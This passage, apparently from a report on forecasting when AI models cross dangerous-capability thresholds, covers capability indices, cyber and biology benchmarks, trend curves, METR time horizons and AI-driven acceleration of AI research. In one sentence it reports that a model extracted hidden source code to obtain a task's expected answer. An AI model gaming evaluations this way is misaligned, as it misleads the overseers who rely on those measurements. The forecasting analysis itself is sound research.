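| Balanced | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 50% | 6.9 |
| Strong with tools | 1.75 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 71% | 2.6 |
| Strong at reasoning | 2.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 29% | 11.3 |

A forecaster who knew only the general score would predict about seven months for all three models. That forecast would be more than four months too late for the model strong with tools, and too early by the same amount for the model strong at reasoning.

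An error of this kind stays the same size however far away the pass mark is, but the error from a difference in growth rates grows with that distance, so it is larger for harder tests. If tool skill rises by 2.4 units a year while reasoning still rises by 1.6, the general score rises by 1.76 a year. That is only 10% faster than before, but the log-odds on the cyber test rise 33% faster. A balanced model family that now scores 6% on the cyber test would reach 80% in 15.6 months, while a forecast from the general score would give 18.9 months.

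Scores alone can't determine what the underlying abilities are. For example, a cyber test with weights of 1 on tool skill and 0.5 on reasoning can also be described with weights of 0.75 on their sum and 0.25 on tool skill minus reasoning. The sum then works as a general ability and the difference as a specialisation. Both descriptions give the same forecasts, so analysts need outside assumptions to choose between them.

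The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, which may be wrong for some dangerous tasks. Knowing more virology doesn't rescue an experiment if the novice can't carry out a practical step. A non-compensatory model multiplies the chances instead:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

If a model has a 99% chance of supplying the right knowledge and a 10% chance of guiding someone through the practical work, the attempt succeeds about 10% of the time, and further gains in knowledge hardly help. If biology thresholds work like this, a forecast based on general scores will be too early while practical skill lags.

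### "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for a second ability in the data behind the ECI. He kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. He then ran a principal component analysis. The first component captured about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks, so it looks like general capability.

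The second component was much smaller. It had positive weights on tests of computer use and long tasks, and negative weights on tests of video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

This second component was only borderline significant when Burnham compared it with components from random data, so it is weak evidence that models specialise. It is even weaker evidence that they specialise only slightly, because his method of filling in missing scores assumes that a model resembles its neighbours on tests it never took, which probably made models look more alike than they are.

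Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in the errors of their single-ability fit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On the image-based GeoBench, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for work with images. Cyber exercises have more in common with coding and computer use than with images, so forecasts based on a general score probably predict that Claude models will reach a given cyber result somewhat later than they actually do.

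Burnham describes two possible reasons for the strong first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Burnham sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

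Forecasts of dangerous capabilities depend on whether we are in a deep or a contingent world. In a deep world, a model could become good at designing pathogens without anyone training it to, and the general capability trend would help predict when. In a contingent world, the general trend continues only for skills that developers keep paying to improve. Cyber skills would keep pace because customers pay for programming, but help with practical laboratory work might fall behind.

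### Four abilities and human test-takers

In August 2026, researchers refitted the ECI with four abilities and added nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. They did this because a single ability can't explain why most people find visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

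The data cover only 6% of the possible pairings, or about six scores per test-taker, which is very little for estimating four abilities. Repeated fits produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added two assumptions. First, experts do at least as well as skilled generalists on every ability, and a committee does at least as well as its members. Second, each release in a model family probably improves on the one before.

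| Ability | Tests that define it | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (visual puzzles) | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP Chemistry and Biology, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro (long tasks) | About level with skilled generalists |
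| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests | Unknown, since nobody has run these tests on the newest models |

The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than the single-ability version, by about 30 times the margin of error. Some of that gain comes from the human test-takers, whose scores a single ability was bound to fit badly, so the gain overstates how much the extra abilities help when comparing AI models with each other.

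The second row contains the most direct evidence on biology. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and its biology and chemistry sections fell on the same axis as ordinary science and mathematics tests. General scientific ability therefore seems to predict hazardous knowledge well. But the best model already scored 87.5% on the biology section, compared with 60.5% for experts in the field. The researchers attribute such scores mainly to breadth of recall, so the scores give little idea of whether a novice could make a pathogen with a model's help.

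Crossing dates also differ by ability. The researchers project that models will pass committees of experts on agentic tasks by mid-2027 but won't pass the top human performers on fluid intelligence until mid-2028. These dates are uncertain because four of the ten runs fitted the scores equally well but placed the human groups differently, which moved some dates by months and others by years.

### An index for cybersecurity

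Epoch AI's domain-specific indices are a simpler way to measure one kind of skill. Each index keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the full index, but re-estimates each model's ability from its scores on that domain's benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI first added 34 cyber benchmarks and refitted the whole index.

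Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates, in an early version with about 15 benchmarks, that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Even a forecaster who followed cyber tests directly would therefore have expected Mythos Preview's score about seven months too late. An error of three or four months from using a general score is tolerable compared with misses of that size.

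The next table compares the models' cyber scores with their general scores. The cyber scores are from October. The general scores are from May for the first two models and October for the last two.

| Model | General score | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 156 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158 | 162 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 171 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 171 |

The largest difference, 4 points, equals about three and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. It is also within the uncertainty of GPT-5.5's general score (interval 155 to 166). A small average difference proves little, because Epoch AI scales each domain index to match the general one. The differences vary by only 3 points between models, which is more informative, though four models is a very small sample.

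The scaling also makes every domain rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so these scores can't show whether cyber skill is growing faster than general ability over the long run, though they can show a sudden jump like Mythos Preview's. To compare long-run rates, an analyst has to go back to the cyber test scores.

Open-weight models provide another check on the general index. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart, in the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a cyber score of 160, between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Between January and May 2026, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on the general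 index, according to Epoch AI.

Using the general lag to predict when an open-weight model will match today's closed models on cyber would therefore give a date two or three months too early. The real error may be smaller, because the comparisons cover different models and periods. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, the UK's AISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months before.

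A model that is months behind the leading models can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which GLM-5.3 worked from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

The cyber index also mixes skills that may not rise together. It mostly measures how well a model exploits a known flaw. OpenAI's Critical threshold also requires finding unknown flaws, and in June Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code. Other evidence on finding unknown flaws was mixed. Organisations that used Mythos Preview recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than their 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false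 alarms.

### Safe behaviour is a separate question

The eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, with 5,255 questions in all, measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth. The ability θ in their analysis is therefore a model's tendency to behave in the ways the benchmarks reward, not its dangerous ability. A model that could explain how to make a weapon but refuses gets the same score as one that refuses and doesn't know how.

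They estimated each model's ability on every benchmark, then looked for common factors using the 134 of their 192 models with complete scores. One factor explained only 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they acknowledge that it isn't clear from the data whether there are two factors or three. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

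Scores on some safety benchmarks are negatively correlated. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard. An average safety score can therefore rise because a model refuses more requests of all kinds.

The study's other main result is that 1% to 3% of a benchmark's questions can stand in for the whole benchmark. For several benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's previous answers, predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. Three fixed tests of 25 questions recovered the three factors. A developer could use the same technique to run dangerous-capability evaluations more often. But the short tests predict scores only on the benchmarks they come from, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say the tests will need recalibrating for future models.

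### Where a general score is good enough

A general capability index is adequate for rough planning around cyber exercises with a clear end point. Recent scores suggest that its forecasts for general-purpose models are off by a few months, which is acceptable for a safeguard that takes a year to build. The index is not adequate for models specialised for hacking, and there is no good evidence that it predicts the ability to find unknown flaws.

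For AI research, the closest evidence is that general ability closely tracks METR's time horizons, which mostly reflect software work. Single tests can predict time horizons far less well. Ho and colleagues found that SWE-bench Verified alone did worse than guessing the average. General scores are much less useful for predicting research judgement. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the best models handled well-defined coding and data analysis but fell short at designing experiments and interpreting results.

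A general capability index predicts scores on biology knowledge tests that models have already passed. No published study appears to correlate general scores with how much models help novices or with success in practical laboratory work, so a general trend alone isn't enough to forecast when models will cross a biology threshold.

Forecasters can rely less on the general index once a dangerous-capability evaluation has enough mid-range scores. Ho and colleagues say it may then be better to extrapolate the evaluation's own scores. Until then, a forecaster can use the general trend for a first estimate of the date and widen the range to account for the trend's past errors on similar evaluations.

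## Will the trend keep its shape?

A forecaster with stable test items and a relevant score still has to decide how ability will rise between now and the crossing. Most of the calculations so far have used a straight line, with ability rising by the same amount each year. A curve fitted to the same scores can give a very different date, and there is often no way to tell from the scores which shape is right.

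### Four curves through the same past

Suppose the best models' scores on a general index rose from 137 to 165 over the last two years. All four of these curves fit that record, with t in years from today:

- **Straight line:** 165 + 14t
- **Broken line:** 13.5 points a year until six months ago, when it reached 157.5, and 17 points a year since
- **Quadratic:** 165.8 + 17t + 1.5t²
- **Saturating:** 121 + 60·σ(1.01(t + 1)), an S-curve with a ceiling of 181

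Over the two years, the curves never differ by more than one point. A single frontier model's ECI is uncertain by about three points either way, so a forecaster couldn't use scores like these to choose between the curves.

| Curve | Months to 175 | Months to 190 | Months to 220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 9 | 21 | 47 |
| Broken line | 6 | 17 | 38 |
| Quadratic | 6 | 15 | 31 |
| Saturating | 14 | never | never |

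A three-point error in the required score moves the straight-line date by less than three months, however far away the threshold is. But the gap between the dates from different curves grows with that distance, so for a threshold several years off, the choice of curve can matter more than the details of the measurement model.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the ECI, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had the highest score when released. It then tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitted two lines that meet at each date, and chose the date with the smallest squared errors. That date was 8 April 2024. Top scores rose by 8.3 points per year before it and 15.5 points per year after it.

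A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters. Epoch AI therefore compared them on two criteria, AIC and BIC, that penalise extra parameters. The broken line scored better on both, with evidence ratios of about 13 to 1 on AIC and 6 to 1 on BIC. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the broken line scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%.

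This is fairly good evidence of a break, but the size and date of the break are uncertain. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI didn't compare the broken line with smooth exponential growth.

Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and heavier use of RL, but OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after that interval ends. A sudden jump in ability could explain the mismatch, because two lines that have to meet can't include a jump, so they bend before it to reach the higher scores that follow. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to non-reasoning and reasoning models and found growth of 6 and 14 points a year, respectively. On the day the first reasoning models came out, their line was already 4.7 points above the other. Extended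 backwards, these separate lines cross in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models.

A forecaster can extrapolate a steeper slope, but can't use the earlier trend to predict a jump. If a new training method brought another jump of 4.7 points, every later threshold crossing would come about four months sooner.

### Testing curves on later data

A curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore used a backtest, which fits a method to earlier data and scores its predictions on later data. The backtest covered four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2's machine-learning tasks.

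The study compared eight curves. The slowest-growing was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at the date t₀. None had a ceiling, so the study could detect an acceleration but couldn't show that a saturating curve fit better.

For the ECI, Epoch AI began the backtest by fitting each curve to scores up to June 2024 and predicting the later ones. It then added one observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main measure was the typical error on predictions up to six months ahead. To see how secure each ranking was, Epoch AI also dropped observations and checked whether a different curve came out best.

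On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models were the most accurate. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves were nearly as accurate, so the study's results did not establish a precise growth rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers' RL hasn't focused on such conditions. But only about a year of WeirdML data came from before reasoning models, so the backtest could easily have missed a real break.

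The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. The faster rate is therefore a reasonable choice for capture-the-flag exercises. Progress on practical laboratory work may not have accelerated. If models are 20 points below a threshold, reaching it would take 17 months at 14 points a year and 40 months at 6 points a year.

### Whether the tests created the break

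Lewis suspects that sharper tests, rather than faster progress, could explain the 2024 break in both the ECI and METR's time horizons. If so, the two measures agree because they share an error.

WeirdML V2 gives this objection some support, because every model attempts the same tasks and progress on them was steady. But progress would also look steady if RL had helped less on those tasks.

One reply is that METR measures a task's length by how long it takes humans, so its scale doesn't depend on which tests people have recently added. This only partly answers the objection, because a mixture of short and long tasks could still bend the trend. The timing is better evidence for a real acceleration, since developers changed their training methods in 2024.

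Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. That is much less than the 85% acceleration in the ECI but still within the ECI's wide interval, so the sizes of the breaks are inconclusive. Some of the acceleration is probably real, but the three measures aren't three independent confirmations of it.

### Four curves for METR's time horizons

METR estimates a time horizon for each AI model and then fits a line through the results. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* instead used a Bayesian item response model to estimate task difficulty, AI ability and the trend together. It treats a task's difficulty as a linear function of the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it, plus a random amount specific to that task. It assumes that AI ability follows a curve over time, with the shape of the curve chosen by the modeler.

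In the analysis, a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve fitted METR's January 2026 data about equally well. The table gives each curve's average crossing date at a 50% success rate, with its 95% interval.

| Curve for ability | Time horizon of one month | Time horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
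| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Judging by the dates, a month here probably means about 720 calendar hours, more than four times a work month. The time horizon grows exponentially if ability follows a straight line, and faster than exponentially if it follows the quadratic. Switching between these trends moves the average date by ten months for the nearer threshold and two and a half years for the distant one.

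Each interval also assumes that its curve is correct. The straight-line interval for 125 years, taken alone, rules out a crossing in 2029, which is about when the quadratic predicts it. The analysis also included a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data barely changed the initial assumption about that date.

### The dispute over 80% time horizons

According to the same analysis, METR's 80% time horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length. If a third of the tasks of that length are easier by 3 units of log-odds and a third are harder by 3, its chances on the three groups are 99%, 80% and 17%, which average 65%. It would average 80% only on shorter tasks. When its chance on a task of average difficulty is 50%, the effects of the easier and harder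 tasks cancel out, so the 50% time horizon doesn't change.

A METR researcher replied that METR's method already allows for much of this. METR fits its curve to every task of a given length, easy and hard, so variation in difficulty flattens the curve and shortens the 80% time horizon. The analyst conceded having misdescribed METR's method. For what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated an 80% time horizon of 42 minutes, while the re-analysis estimated about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and about 5 minutes when it averaged over all tasks.

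A statistician who works with METR also averaged over easy and hard tasks, and got 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's. The two analyses probably differ partly because many human times are only estimates. The re-analysis counted errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, while the statistician treated measured and estimated times separately. The tenfold correction is therefore not well supported, but the 80% time horizon is much less certain than the 50% one. In the re-analysis, averaging over all tasks delayed the one-month crossing by 20 months with a straight-line trend and 11 months with a quadratic one.

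### The frontier in late 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Bogaart and colleagues reported that it had a record ECI of 174. Epoch AI's September trend predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% band from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend and at the upper edge of the band. If the pace hadn't changed, about one in 20 frontier models would score above the band.

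The previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, was closer to the trend line. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it a score of 166, which later rose to 169. The trend passed 166 in late September. Epoch AI changed its method between the September trend and the November scores, but the change moved the stronger models' scores by only about one point on average.

Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is one data point. Suppose a pass mark requires an ECI of 180. There are at least three ways to read the new score:

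- If Fable 5.2 is an outlier and the old line still holds, the frontier reaches 180 in September 2027.
- If there was a one-off jump and growth continues from 174 at 14 points a year, it gets there in April 2027.
- If growth has doubled to 28 points a year, it gets there in late January 2027.

The next few frontier models should help distinguish these, but a developer that waits for them could use up most of its notice.

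### Anthropic's slope test

Anthropic has more data than the public because its internal version of the index includes unreleased models. According to the guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version comes from the safety evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview.

To look for signs that AI is accelerating its own development, Anthropic fits one line to the scores of its frontier models before a chosen date and another to the scores of those after it. It then divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before.

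Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, put the earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year, based on eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or five months ahead. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was about 1.0 point above the line, which is within the normal error. It scored below Mythos Preview, so it didn't count towards the frontier slope.

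The ratio depends heavily on where the break goes. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With a break at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.3. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6, so one score almost entirely determined the slope after that break. The ratio alone can't show what caused an acceleration, and Anthropic attributed the jump to human research.

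More models have since made the estimate steadier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the ratio was about 1.7 in a later system card and rose to about 1.9 when METR included newer internal models. He says one could still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

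The 1.9 figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent more than 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

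METR compared how fast Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 with how fast they improved from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% interval for the ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and different choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a ratio near 1.3 or 3.

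METR guessed that AI's contribution to research explains about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were probably more important in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these conclusions.

The slope also matters because Anthropic uses it to define a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's July 2026 policy describes "dramatically accelerated progress" as at least twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. A forecaster who extends a straight line will never predict this crossing, because the threshold is a change in slope.

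Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. The public index can't show which is right, because an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2. In METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

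### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI is causing the acceleration, the next question is whether the effect will grow. Cotra points out that researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of training methods. If each normally supplies half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate.

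Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple economic model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for this, Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

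These figures are very uncertain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

By Cotra's reasoning, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled rate. The curve keeps bending upwards if that help grows even faster, but progress slows again as ideas run out if it stops growing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

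### Limits on compute and reinforcement learning

Slower growth in compute would bend the curve the other way. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The further slowdown since 2024 is not statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations.

Ho and colleagues estimate that progress with compute held fixed is about 55% of the normal rate. If compute stopped growing, gains would therefore slow from 14 points a year to roughly 7.6, and going from 165 to 190 would take roughly 39 months instead of 21. The delay could be longer if companies also had less compute for experiments, since better methods depend on those experiments.

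Reinforcement learning (RL) may have given developers a temporary boost. When RL uses 1% of a model's compute, a developer can increase RL compute tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Once RL uses half, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. From then on, RL compute can grow only about as fast as total compute.

*METR Time Horizons* used this argument in early 2026 to predict that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. It estimated growth at about tenfold a year at the time, up from threefold before 2024. No slowdown was visible by November. METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months still equals tenfold growth a year, and pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026. The argument could still prove right in 2027, since better pretraining or help from AI may be hiding the effect.

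### Release dates and internal dates

Most public trends use each model's release date, but the model existed inside the company before then. Anthropic's chart of its engineers' output gives separate dates for internal access to Mythos Preview and for its announcement. OpenAI also warned about Astra in August, before releasing the model.

If the gap between finishing a model and releasing it never changed, the public trend would have the right slope but run late. When the gap changes, the slope is wrong too. Suppose a company improves its models steadily but shortens the gap from six months to two. It then releases 12 months of progress in eight months, so its public models seem to improve 1.5 times as fast as they really did. If the gap grew from two months to six, the same progress would take 16 months to appear and look 25% slower than it was.

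Mixing the two kinds of date causes a similar error. On Anthropic's index, Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 169.9, and an unreleased model from November scored 186.3. Those dates are about five months apart, which implies a rate of 39 points a year. If Fable 5 was finished two months before its release, the gap is about seven months and the rate is 28 points a year.

The right date to forecast depends on the threshold. For a threshold about helping novices with biological weapons, the release date usually matters most, because the public can't use a model before then. For one about AI research, the danger starts when a company's own staff begin to use the model. If internal models are four months ahead of public ones, a forecast based on public releases overstates the company's time to prepare by four months.

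## How past forecasts have fared

Several curves can fit the same past scores, so the best way to judge a forecasting method is by how well it predicted results that were not yet known. Enough such predictions now exist to show roughly how large the errors are, but most are about ordinary benchmarks rather than the thresholds in safety frameworks.

### How to test a forecasting method

A backtest should give the forecaster only the information that was available at some past date. For a threshold forecast, that takes four steps:

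1. Pick a cut-off date and fit the trend to models released before it.
2. Estimate the difficulty and slope of every item or benchmark again, using those models alone.
3. Predict the scores of later models and the date on which one of them reaches the pass mark.
4. Repeat this from several cut-off dates and count how often the stated intervals contain the outcome.

Holding out a random share of the models instead lets the fit use data from after the date being forecast, which can make the error look much smaller. For example, Epoch AI's piecewise-linear fit to the ECI steepens from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024. A forecaster who extended the earlier line from that date would have been 10.8 points too low by October 2025, or about eight months of progress at the new rate. With a random split, the fit would include models from September and November 2025, so predicting an October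 model would only require interpolating between them, and the error might be a point or two.

Item parameters can leak future information into a backtest too, because a hard test's difficulty becomes clear only once stronger models take it. A backtest that starts in 2024 but uses difficulties estimated in 2026 gives the forecaster two years of hindsight.

Nguyen and Fithian held out tasks but included results from all 26 AI models in the fit, so their test doesn't show how well a trend predicts later models.

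Forecast dates need to be checked separately from forecast scores, because the same error in a score can mean very different errors in time. For example, if a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 per index point and ability rises by 15 points a year, a forecast that is 8 percentage points too low is under three months behind when the best model actually scores 50%, but more than five months behind when it scores 90%.

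Intervals should contain the outcome about as often as they claim to, but a forecaster can achieve that by making them uselessly wide. The interval score penalises both faults:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) · miss

Here l and u are the ends of the interval, α is the probability left outside it, and "miss" is how far outside it the outcome fell. Lower scores are better. A 24-month 80% interval that contains the crossing date scores 24. A six-month 80% interval that misses the date by two months scores 6 + 10 × 2 = 26, which is slightly worse.

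The forecaster also has to decide in advance how to measure the outcome. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% when METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, that moves a crossing date by nearly three months, with no change in the model. METR (2026) also found that its June measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

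### Six routes to a benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues ran one of the few published backtests that follow most of these rules. They compared six ways to predict the scores of frontier models. Two go straight from training compute or release date to a benchmark score, through an S-curve. The other four first predict a measure of general capability and then convert it into a score:

capability = c·x + d

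score = σ(e·capability + f)

Here x is the release date or the logarithm of training compute, and c, d, e and f are fitted constants. One capability measure was the first principal component of the models' benchmark scores. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the capability line to frontier models only, but fitted the S-curve to every model because they assumed that the relationship between capability and score is the same for all of them.

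The data covered 38 models and six question-and-answer benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group, then the oldest two, then the oldest three, each time predicting the next group. For each fit, they calculated the principal component from the data available up to that point. When they tested the capability measures separately, they also left out the benchmark they were predicting. Elo ratings need similar care because a model's rating can shift as newer models join the comparison.

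The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models. This measures the typical size of an error, giving extra weight to large errors. An error of 0.082 is 8.2 percentage points.

| Starting point | Straight to score | Through Elo | Through principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |

Release date gave the most accurate forecasts only for frontier models, and only when the forecast went through a capability measure. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models directly from each measure, release date had the largest error, at 0.146, against 0.102 for compute, 0.080 for Elo and 0.068 for the principal component. Developers release weak and strong models every month, so release date is a poor predictor of a typical model's score, but the best models improve fairly steadily.

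These errors probably understate the risk in a real threshold forecast. Few models are at the frontier, and some of the test periods were only two months long. The benchmarks also measured question answering, while Pimpale and colleagues went on to forecast the performance of agents nearly a year ahead.

### How the 2025 agent forecasts turned out

For those forecasts, published in early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings. They used Elo because almost every leading model had a rating. They tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with simple agent software, and METR supplied scores for eight models on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code, and 1 matches the level human experts reached.

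The "low-elicitation" forecasts came from the forecasters' own simple set-up, and the "high-elicitation" forecasts added the best results on public leaderboards. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025.

| Test | Low-elicitation forecast, January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast, January 2026 | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
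| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 |

The low-elicitation forecasts can't be scored fairly against these results, because developers tune their set-ups. A fair check would run the same simple set-up on the newer models. The choice of set-up can change scores a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple set-up and 62% with the best public one. It also affects the forecast dates. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation and 22 months later, in January 2028, with low elicitation.

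On Cybench, even the high-elicitation forecast was 16 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had noted that far less effort had gone into eliciting performance on this test, so the leaderboard results gave little idea of what better tools could do. They had also warned that reasoning models might improve faster than the models in their data, almost all of which had improved through larger pretraining runs. Both warnings proved relevant, but the scores don't show how much of the error each factor caused.

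RE-Bench provides a rare chance to compare a forecast crossing date with the actual one. Pimpale and colleagues expected a model to reach a score of 1 around December 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 1.13, so the forecast was at least 13 months too late. The comparison is imperfect because Gemini's score covers only five of the seven problems. The forecast's 95% interval contained the outcome, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is far too wide to help a developer decide when to prepare.

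The SWE-bench forecast was too high. One likely reason is that the S-curve allowed for scores up to 100%, but OpenAI later found faults in 16% of the benchmark's tasks. Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks held scores down, because it estimates an error rate of 5% to 10% and found that at least one model had solved 87% of the tasks. But models can pass some faulty tasks by remembering leaked answers, so the 87% doesn't show that the faults had no effect on scores.

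### Why low scores are hard to extrapolate

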